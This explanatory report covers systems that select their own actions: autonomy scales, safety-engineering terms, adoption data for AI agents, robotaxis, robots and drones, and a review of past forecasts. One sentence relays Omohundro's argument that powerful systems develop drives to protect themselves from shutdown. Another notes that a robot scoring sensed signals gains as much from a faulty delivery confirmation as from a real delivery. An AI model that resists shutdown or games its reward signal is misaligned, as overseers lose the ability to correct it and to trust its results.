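# Systems that select their own actions: how fast they are spreading and what that means for safety engineering

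## What does it mean for a system to select its own actions?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that works out for itself at least some of what it will do to pursue goals that people have given it. Examples include driverless cars, robots that plan their own paths, and software agents that write and test code. A preprogrammed system, such as a lift or a washing machine, responds to each foreseen situation in a way that an engineer fixed beforehand. Safety engineering developed mostly around preprogrammed systems, and many of its methods depend on somebody being able to list the system's responses.

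The computer scientist Steve Omohundro distinguished autonomous systems from preprogrammed ones. The designer of an autonomous system chooses its goals, and the system searches for and selects at least some aspects of the actions that will best achieve them. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that most systems at the time behaved in preprogrammed ways, and that a human supplied the action when a situation called for a novel one. He thought autonomous systems were rare in the early 2010s and expected them to become much more common.

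Preprogrammed systems fail too, often because the designer neglected some of the operating conditions, such as users, weather or other machines. Omohundro gives the example of the $500 million Ariane 5 rocket that exploded shortly after takeoff on June 4, 1996. Its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a signed 16-bit one, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most that format can hold. He also cites treatment software that miscalculated radiation doses for 28 patients in Panama City in 2000, at least eight of whom died. Errors like the Ariane one are terrible, but an engineer can find the line of code responsible and say what it should have done.

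### A delivery robot, built twice

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and suppose two versions are on sale.

The cheaper robot follows a line on the floor. If its sensor detects anything within a metre, it stops and waits for the way to clear. Before the robot leaves the factory, its designer can write down its whole route and its response to every situation she has thought of, but she cannot be sure she has thought of them all. If someone parks a bed across the line at two in the morning, the robot will stop, as designed, and wait with a patient's antibiotics until somebody moves the bed.

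The other version gets a map, a destination, a penalty for each second of travel and a much larger penalty for passing close to a person. It plans its own path and takes another corridor when it meets the bed. The designer knows the goal, the penalties, the map, the search method and the top speed, but not the route. A floor laid out as a grid of five blocks by five has 252 equally short routes between opposite corners, even before considering detours or the people, trolleys and doors the robot might meet. Omohundro argued that in complex situations it is impractical for the designer to examine every possible operating condition and the system's response to each.

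A system does not need randomness to select its own actions. Given the same map and sensor readings, the planning robot may well produce the same route every time, and a patient engineer could work it out by hand. For most situations, though, nobody will have done so before the robot encounters them.

### The formula for rational action

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, uses Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, to explain how a system chooses its actions when nobody has told it what to do. A goal like "prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not enough for its control software, because interceptions sometimes fail and each one uses two interceptors at $50,000 apiece, against rockets that often cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The software therefore has to weigh the expected cost of the harm against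 the expected cost of stopping it.

Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number showing how desirable it is. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently, so Omohundro expects the designers of important systems to make them maximise expected utility, or something close to it.

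The planning robot is a small example of this. Suppose the main corridor takes three minutes when it is clear and ten when it is crowded with visitors, while the back corridor always takes five. Suppose also that utility falls with travel time. If the robot estimates from its records that the chance of a crowd is one in five, the main corridor averages 4.4 minutes and the robot takes it. If the chance is two in five, the average rises to 5.8 minutes and the robot takes the back corridor, even though no engineer wrote a rule about visiting hours.

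The slides *positive artificial intelligence* (2014) reduce the method to four steps: have a utility function, have a model of the world, choose the action with the highest expected utility, and update the model according to what happens. As a formula, in condensed notation, it looks like this:

$$A_t^R=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\sum_{h}U(h)\;P(h\mid A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},\;a,\;A_{t+1}^R,\ldots,A_N^R)$$

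Time runs in steps from 1 to $N$, the end of the job, and $t$ is the present step. Each $A$ is an action, and $a$ is the action under consideration now. A history, $h$, is one complete sequence of sensor readings from the first step to the last, beginning with the readings the system already has. $U$ is the utility of that history, and $P$ is its probability given the actions already taken, $a$, and the later actions. The sigma sums utility times probability over every such history, and "argmax" picks the action that makes this sum largest. The superscript $R$ marks a rational action, one that this same rule selects. Later actions carry it as well, because the value of turning left now depends on what the robot will do at the next junction, which depends on what it senses there.

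For safety, it matters that $U$ scores what the system senses, which may differ from what is true. If the robot's utility counts "delivery confirmed" signals, a faulty signal raises its utility as much as a delivered box does.

Nobody can run the full calculation on a problem of any size. With $S$ possible sensor readings and $A$ possible actions, a straightforward version takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ computing steps, as Omohundro notes. Allow the delivery robot a mere ten possible readings, four possible moves and a trip of 20 steps, and the count comes to about $2\times10^{33}$. A computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 70 million years. So every real system approximates:

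- A path planner usually assumes one likely future instead of summing over all of them, searches the map for the route with the lowest total penalty, and plans again when the sensors disagree with the map.
- A learned driving policy does most of the work in advance: training adjusts a neural network until it tends to produce actions that score well, or that match good human driving, and on the road the network turns each set of sensor readings directly into a steering and speed command.
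- A language-model agent receives its goal as text, generates a next step that its training has made likely to help (a web search, say, or an edit to a file), reads the result and repeats.

The learned driving policy does not fit Omohundro's definition neatly. The search took place during training, and afterwards the network may be a fixed rule that maps sensor readings to commands, with no search in the car. For safety purposes it still belongs with the autonomous systems, because no designer wrote its responses and nobody has inspected more than a sample of them.

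Omohundro expected approximations to improve with computing power. In his account, designs progress from simple stimulus and response through learning and deliberation to self-improvement. He argued that the powerful ones tend to develop harmful drives, such as protecting themselves from shutdown.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today covers cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, adapted it from a German government institute's list, added a top level, and first published it in 2014. The latest wording is in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026).

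*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | Driving features | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | (no such level) |
| 1 | Support for steering or speed; the driver supervises continually | User as operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Support for steering and speed; the driver supervises continually | User as collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks |
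| 3 | The car drives under defined conditions; a human takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction | User as consultant: the agent leads and seeks the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | The car drives under defined conditions and needs no human to reduce risk | User as approver: the agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | The car drives under all conditions in which humans can | User as observer: the agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs and switch it off |

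The level numbers on the driving and agent scales do not correspond. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as its example of Level 4. Passengers in those taxis approve none of the manoeuvres, whereas the user of a Level 4 agent is there to approve its actions. Driving Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the range of conditions in which the car can drive itself, which the agent scale does not cover. Readers who see a product described as "Level 4" therefore need to know which scale is meant.

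The driving scale fits Omohundro's split between goals and actions rather well. SAE's *J3016* (2021) divides driving into strategic effort (whether, when and where to go), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, choosing a speed) and operational effort (split-second corrections), and its levels cover the tactical and operational parts. A person normally chooses the destination, even at Level 5. In a taxi fleet, software may choose routes and even destinations, but within purposes that a dispatcher has defined.

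SAE's engineers have deprecated the word "autonomous", and SAE Update (2022) attributes its popularity to casual use by people outside the field.

Both scales measure how much a human has to do, not whether the system selects its own actions. The line-following robot makes its rounds at night with no human involved, so it would rank near the top on user involvement alone, even though it is not autonomous at all in Omohundro's sense. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) avoids this problem in its own scale for artificial agents by treating a hard-coded task as the equivalent of Level 0.

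### Capability, permission and supervision

Much confusion about autonomy comes from failing to distinguish capability (what a system can do), permission to act (what people let it do without asking) and absence of supervision (nobody is watching who could step in). The planning robot may be capable of finding a way through the operating theatres but not permitted to take it, because its map marks them as off limits. It still selects every turn even if a porter walks beside it all day to supervise it.

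Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They take one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, and ask it at each of the five levels to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 4, the agent chooses the datasets itself and stops mainly for things like a login or final approval of the report's format. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report. They also point out that an agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised all day, while one with many powerful tools might constantly stop to ask the user.

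This distinction seems right, but the proposed test blurs it again. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then gradually add human help until the agent passes some threshold, and assign the level based on how much help it needed. An agent that fails alone because it is incompetent would then get the same low rating as one built to consult its user.

Requiring a user's approval can also limit an agent less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues note that if a Level 4 agent can do something risky after one click of approval, its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent that needs no click. They worry about users who approve without reading.

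Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence that the three do not always go together in practice. It examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users still supervised the agent, but instead of approving each step, they stepped in when something went wrong. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between stops), compared with 5% for newcomers.

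Anthropic concludes that people grant models less latitude than they can handle. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success, yet only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a human would need and the other measures how long the agent ran. The finding that users' habits shift gradually, without jumps at each new model, also supports the conclusion.

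A single product can also span several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the five-level scale to 30 products and placed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4. They placed HubSpot's business agents at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer was setting them up and at Level 5 once an event, such as a database change, could trigger them automatically. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers probably conflict less than they seem to, because a HubSpot agent can finish a narrow job with no human involved and still be far from governing itself. Staufer and colleagues explicitly use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent will.

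Levels of driving automation similarly apply to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. The manufacturer assigns each level according to the feature's design. Under SAE's definitions, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. That is a sensible rule for a taxonomy, but it means that a car's level is not evidence that anyone is watching the road.

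### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Safety engineers use a handful of ordinary-looking words in fixed senses, and the delivery robot can illustrate them all.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The robot moving at full speed two metres from a patient on crutches is a hazard, whether or not they collide. So is the robot standing unlocked in a public corridor with morphine on board.

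A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, the robot must stay below 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person, never enter the theatres, and either deliver within 15 minutes or alert the pharmacy. The specification can include the route for the line-following robot, but it must hold for every route the planning robot might choose.

*Verification* is checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers might run the robot past a dummy on crutches a few hundred times and measure its speed, or prove from the code that the speed command cannot exceed the limit.

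*Validation* means checking that a system that meets its specification gives people what they need. A robot could obey every rule above, and so pass verification, but still fail validation by moving slowly in front of a resuscitation team because nobody wrote a rule about getting out of the way.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A year without an accident might make the hospital's managers confident, but whether that confidence is justified depends on how far the robot travelled and who was around it.

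A *safety case* sets all this out as a structured argument. Feng and colleagues say it contains the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which the case holds. For the robot, the scope might be the adult wards on two named floors while the lifts are working. If the hospital then sends it to the children's ward, where patients are too short for the sensor's beam to detect and may chase the robot, the case no longer applies and someone has to make a new one.

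## How common are such systems today?

Nobody keeps an official count of systems that select their own actions. The nearest substitutes are usage logs from AI companies, surveys of businesses, ride counts from taxi operators and sales figures for robots. Several of these do not separate autonomous systems from machines that follow a fixed program or are controlled by a remote pilot. The records are best for software agents, because their makers can log every step.

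### AI agents at work

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sources of data. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A tool call is a single use of a tool by the model, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees each call in isolation and cannot reconstruct the job it belonged to. The second source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

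Most turns in Claude Code are short. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, became more varied, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

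Individual users may have kept handing over more work even though the median turn length stayed flat. People auto-approve more as they gain experience, so an influx of new users can hide growing trust among existing ones. Turn length is also only a rough proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so looks less autonomous. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

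On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and Anthropic cannot tell how many of these were simulated.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes found a human where there was none. The figure also misses any review a customer does later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, against 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler.

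Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The share of agents that write software may be smaller, because coding can take more calls than other tasks. An agent that edits the same file forty times contributes forty calls, while one that books a restaurant table may contribute three. The data also come from a single provider, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

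Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It measures who made the decisions instead of how long the turns lasted. A classifier identified the important decisions in each session and sorted them into planning, such as choosing an approach or deciding when the job is finished, and execution, such as choosing which files to edit and which commands to use. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

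This figure is the closest available match to Omohundro's definition, in which people choose the goal and the system finds the actions. It also shows that the division of decisions between users and Claude varies. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it controlled both planning and execution. The study probably understates how much agents decide in Claude Code as a whole, because it leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

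A system's autonomy depends on the product as well as the model. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran the same model, Sonnet, which fits the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision.

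Anthropic is an example of very heavy use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March, and that agents waiting for a human accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The six-to-one ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that agents did six times as much work. Few other companies are likely to use agents this heavily.

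Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and developers publish MCP tools for others to download. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 of these tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, as perception, reasoning or action tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

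That is good evidence of a shift from answering to acting, but we can infer little from it about how many agents there are. "Use" here means downloads, for the 42,498 tools that had download data, and Stein could not observe whether anyone's agent then called the tool. We can also learn from an action tool what an agent can do, but not whether a person approves each step. Software's share is even larger here than in Anthropic's data, at 90% of downloads. AI coding agents are also helping to build the tools. The share of new MCP servers (the packages that contain the tools) with signs of AI co-authorship rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

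### What the products allow

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documents what agent products are designed to do, while usage logs cover what people do with them. The researchers selected 30 products from 95 candidates. To qualify, a system had to work at Level 2 or above on the five-level scale for agents, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use it without engineering skills. The index leaves out narrow coding tools and anything that companies keep in-house, so it describes the best-known general-purpose products rather than all agents in use.

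The products fell into three groups with rather different levels of autonomy:

- The 12 chat applications with tools mostly work at Levels 1 to 3. The agent carries out a set of actions and then waits for the next prompt.
- The five browser agents, which click and type on web pages, work at Levels 4 and 5. Users of some of them, such as Perplexity's Comet, have little chance to step in before the task ends.
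- The 13 business platforms tend to show the same split as HubSpot's: Level 1 or 2 while a person designs the agent, and often Levels 3 to 5 once it is running.

An office worker may use a chatbot that waits after every answer, while an agent elsewhere in the building updates customer records overnight. The agent chooses more of its own actions, even though the chatbot is much more visible.

Developers disclose much less about safety than about features. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (eight for each product), 135 had no public information. For 25 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found nothing about testing by outsiders. Only four products had a safety document written for the agent and not just for the model inside it, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the permissions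 its users grant. Four products that act on their own had no documented way to stop them.

Companies may have safeguards that they have not documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues worked from public material and did not test the agents, and only four of the companies they contacted sent substantive comments. A bank may well see unpublished test results under contract, but a hospital choosing an agent from a website would have little information to judge it by.

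### Why the surveys disagree

Depending on the survey, AI has reached about a fifth of American businesses or nearly nine tenths of organisations. Both figures can be honest.

The high estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. In organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

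McKinsey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to this report's subject. But "scaling" is vague, because it can cover both a company with thousands of agents and a company that has moved one agent past the pilot stage. No more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one business function. Staufer and colleagues also warn that reports of this kind are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

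The low figure comes from the Census Bureau, whose *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 19.8% of US firms used AI in any business function in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that uses the same survey, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Part of the apparent growth since 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for emails could reasonably answer no.

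The biggest source of confusion is the difference between counting firms and counting their workers. If a town has 99 shops of ten people each and one factory with 990 workers, and only the factory uses AI, then 1% of the town's firms use AI but half of its workers are at a firm that does. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ about 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%.

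Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found AI in 18% of firms. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models. Allen thinks the results differ mostly because the surveys sampled different groups and counted different things.

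Differences in weighting may explain less of the largest gap between surveys than they seem to. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that weighting them by employment raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest must come from factors such as the wording of the questions, who answers for the firm, and executives' wish to look modern, all of which Allen also discusses. The Census survey could also have its own bias, since its response rate is around 10%.

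The Census figures cover any use of AI, not specifically systems that select their own actions. A firm counts as a user even if an employee only polishes a letter with a chatbot, and writing or editing is the most common worker use of generative AI in the survey by Bonney and colleagues. A business that runs AI agents should also answer yes to a question about any AI, so the Census figures give a rough ceiling, and the share of American firms with agents is probably well below a fifth. McKinsey's 22% for "smaller" organisations is consistent with this, because McKinsey's "smaller" group includes companies with $900 million in revenue, which are far larger than most American firms.

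In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of firms that let agents make production changes without review, or planned to, fell from 75% to 56%. A production change alters a live system that customers or staff depend on. The question covers both current practice and plans, so the drop may reflect cancelled plans more than withdrawn permissions. It is compatible with the rise in McKinsey's figures, because a company can run more agents and also check them more closely.

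### Taxis, trucks and robots

Robotaxis are the clearest physical example. The passenger gives a destination, and the car chooses its lane, speed and gaps in traffic. Waymo reported about 10,000 rides a week in the United States in May 2023, 50,000 a year later and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 the figure was more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). The fleet is small for so many rides, with more than 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 2,500 in November 2025.

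In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 988,000 rides in the third quarter of 2024, some with a safety operator on board, and 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the same quarter of 2025, or roughly 240,000 a week. Its competitor Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis by late 2025. These figures come from the companies themselves, but they are easier to interpret than survey answers about "scaling" because a paid ride is a definite event.

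A car with an empty driver's seat may still be driven by a person. In Las Vegas, the company Vay delivers rental cars with nobody inside, and a person drives them remotely by video link. Waymo also employs remote staff, but they respond to the car's requests for guidance, such as which side of an obstruction to pass, while its software keeps driving. A count of "driverless cars" that includes both would mix remote-controlled cars with cars that select their own actions.

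Driverless trucks have started later and on fewer roads. Kodiak began running trucks without drivers on private roads in the Texas oilfields around the end of 2024. Aurora began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The observer was not there to drive, so supervision increased without any change in what the trucks could do.

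Delivery drones vary more in how far they choose their own actions. Zipline, one of the largest operators, passed one million commercial deliveries in April 2024. Its aircraft fly along planned routes but can detect other aircraft and manoeuvre around them. Much of the flight is therefore close to preprogrammed, and the drone's own choices matter most when something unexpected appears.

Robot counts don't show how many robots select their own actions. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but many of them repeat a programmed weld or lift in the same place thousands of times a day. The federation also counted nearly 200,000 professional service robots sold that year, of which 102,900 were for transport and logistics. That category would include both hospital robots from the earlier example, and the sales count doesn't show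 how many buyers chose the one that plans its own route. About 20 million consumer robots were also sold. Modern robot vacuum cleaners map rooms and plan their paths, so they may be the most common autonomous robots in the world.

### Weapons

Drones are now common weapons, but most do not choose their targets. A typical small attack drone in Ukraine has a pilot who steers it using its camera feed. A long-range drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch is preprogrammed, no matter how far it travels alone. The Pentagon uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

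Weapons that select their own targets have existed since at least the 1990s, when Israel introduced the Harpy, which circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives at the source. A United Nations panel on Libya reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones there had been set to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of them had killed someone in that mode. Outsiders can rarely tell, because the same drone can run with or without a human choosing the target.

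In the more common, narrower form of autonomy today, a pilot picks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The system selects its own movements but not the target. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, put Ukraine's purchases of AI-enhanced drones in 2024 at about 10,000 out of roughly two million drones of all kinds, or about 0.5%. The share has very likely grown since, but governments have strong reasons not to publish it.

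The Pentagon plans to unite its drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Drone efforts include many remote-controlled aircraft, so the command's eventual size will be a poor guide to how many weapons select targets.

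| Domain | Count or rate | Date | Degree of autonomy | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Claude made about 80% of execution decisions in Claude Code | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | User does most of the planning; agent chooses most steps | Good for one product; excludes non-interactive use |
| Agents on Anthropic's API | At most about 73% of tool calls had a human involved | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Varies by customer | Fair; one provider, and a model did the classifying |
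| Public agent tools | Action tools were 65% of use, up from 27% | Feb 2026 | Agent can act; approval unknown | Fair; downloads, not calls |
| Agents in large organisations | 40% of respondents report scaling them | May to June 2026 | Plans and executes several steps | Weak on scale; self-reported |
| AI of any kind in US firms | 19.8% of firms | May 2026 | Often none | Good on AI use; silent on action selection |
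| Robotaxis, United States | Over 500,000 Waymo rides a week | Nov 2026 | Driving Level 4 | Good; company count of definite events |
| Robotaxis, China | 3.1 million Apollo Go rides in a quarter | Jul to Sep 2025 | Driving Level 4 | Good, but over a year old |
| Driverless trucks | Early commercial services in Texas | 2025 | Software drives on limited routes; observers on some trucks | Fair; few operators |
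| Delivery drones | One million Zipline deliveries in total | Apr 2024 | Planned routes, with some avoidance manoeuvres | Fair; one company, and old |
| Transport and logistics robots | 102,900 sold | 2024 | From fixed paths to self-planned routes | Good on sales; poor on autonomy |
| Military drones, Ukraine | About 10,000 AI-enhanced, of some two million | 2024 | Mostly tracking a target that a person chose | Weak; old, and much is secret |

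## Why were they expected to spread, and what do forecasters expect now?

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, argued that humans slow decisions down, that rivals in war and business gain by taking humans out of the decision process, that autonomous software is cheap to copy, and that computing power keeps growing. He therefore expected "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so". That decade has now passed, so we can check both his reasoning and his date.

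### Omohundro's argument, step by step

The argument starts with speed, because a system that needs a person to supply every novel response can go no faster than that person. Omohundro's examples include high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, last-second bidding in online auctions, and missile defence.

This is correct but incomplete, because a fast system doesn't have to select its own actions. An airbag reacts far faster than any driver and is preprogrammed. Designers need a system that searches for its actions only when situations come too fast for people and are too varied to list in advance, as when several rockets arrive at once on different paths. The need for fast reactions also explains little about software engineering, where AI agents have spread furthest. Programmers rarely need to react within milliseconds, and companies use coding agents mostly because programmers'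 time is expensive.

Competition gives organizations a reason to remove humans from decisions, because humans are slow. If one trading firm or army gains by doing this, its rivals have to follow or lose. Omohundro thought this pressure was strongest in the military. His slides, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, quote a 2010 report in which the US Air Force promised "significant time-domain operational advantages" over adversaries who decide at human speed.

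But competitors can also lose by removing humans too early. On 1 August 2012, six months before Omohundro's post, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, losing the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes. US exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast, partly so that people can catch up. Commanders also have reason to be cautious, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In Ukraine, radio jamming seems to have been the main reason for the move towards autonomy, more than the slowness of pilots.

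For software, the claim about copying has held up best. Omohundro described a proposal for agents that would run small web businesses by themselves, such as renting out storage. They would take payment in bitcoin and hire people online for the parts they couldn't do. Once an agent made a profit, its owner could copy it almost for free, whereas a business that needs a lot of human work is expensive to copy.

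Running the copies costs money, though. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, based on list prices. A robotaxi company also has to buy a car for every copy of its driving software.

Copies of a system also share its faults. In October 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations across the country because every car ran much the same software. If a human taxi driver did this, only that driver would lose their licence. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Omohundro says little in his post about liability or public distrust, which mattered more in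 this case than the low cost of copying.

Omohundro based his expectation of growing computing power on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 40% a year. The computing used in AI has grown much faster, by three to four times a year according to figures in *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, because companies bought many more chips as well as better ones. Omohundro was therefore right about the growth in computing power, and even understated it, but no one in 2013 could have predicted from hardware alone that a model trained to predict text would learn to program.

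### How the forecasts of that period turned out

Omohundro's "the next decade or so", written in early 2013, means roughly 2023 to 2025. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 coding agents were doing substantial work. His date was therefore about right, though the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong because he never said what would count as "very powerful". He was less accurate about where the systems would appear first, since he expected the strongest pressure in war. Software agents now choose most of their own steps, while people still pick the targets for most military drones.

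The military documents Omohundro cites are difficult to score as predictions. According to a newspaper article he quotes, the Air Force report predicted that humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030, which is still more than three years away. A 2011 Defense Department roadmap named supervised autonomy as the current goal for unmanned ground vehicles and full autonomy as the ultimate one. That is a statement of intent, and the passage he quotes gives no date for achieving it.

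His slides also collect forecasts about jobs, and they misstate one of them. They attribute to Oxford the view that 47% of jobs are "to be automated" in a decade or two. In 2013, Frey and Osborne actually estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk, meaning that computers could potentially do the work. They did not forecast how much of it employers would automate. Most of the current dispute also involves this difference between what could be automated and what will be.

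Carmakers made bolder promises and gave dates for them. Their prototypes drove well on most days, and they thought little work remained. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was one of the few who publicly predicted slower progress. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every January since.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's chairman (2011): a million robots in its factories | 2014 | About 30,000 built |
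| Nissan (2013): self-driving cars at affordable prices | 2020 | Missed |
| Omohundro (2013): very powerful autonomous systems | About 2023 to 2025 | About right, but loosely worded |
| Gartner (2014): software or robots take a third of jobs | 2025 | Nowhere near |
| Ford (2016): high-volume driverless cars for ride services | 2021 | Missed; its self-driving partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk (2019): over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
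| Brooks (2018): no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered this years earlier |
| US Air Force (2010): humans the weakest link in many systems | 2030 | Not yet due |

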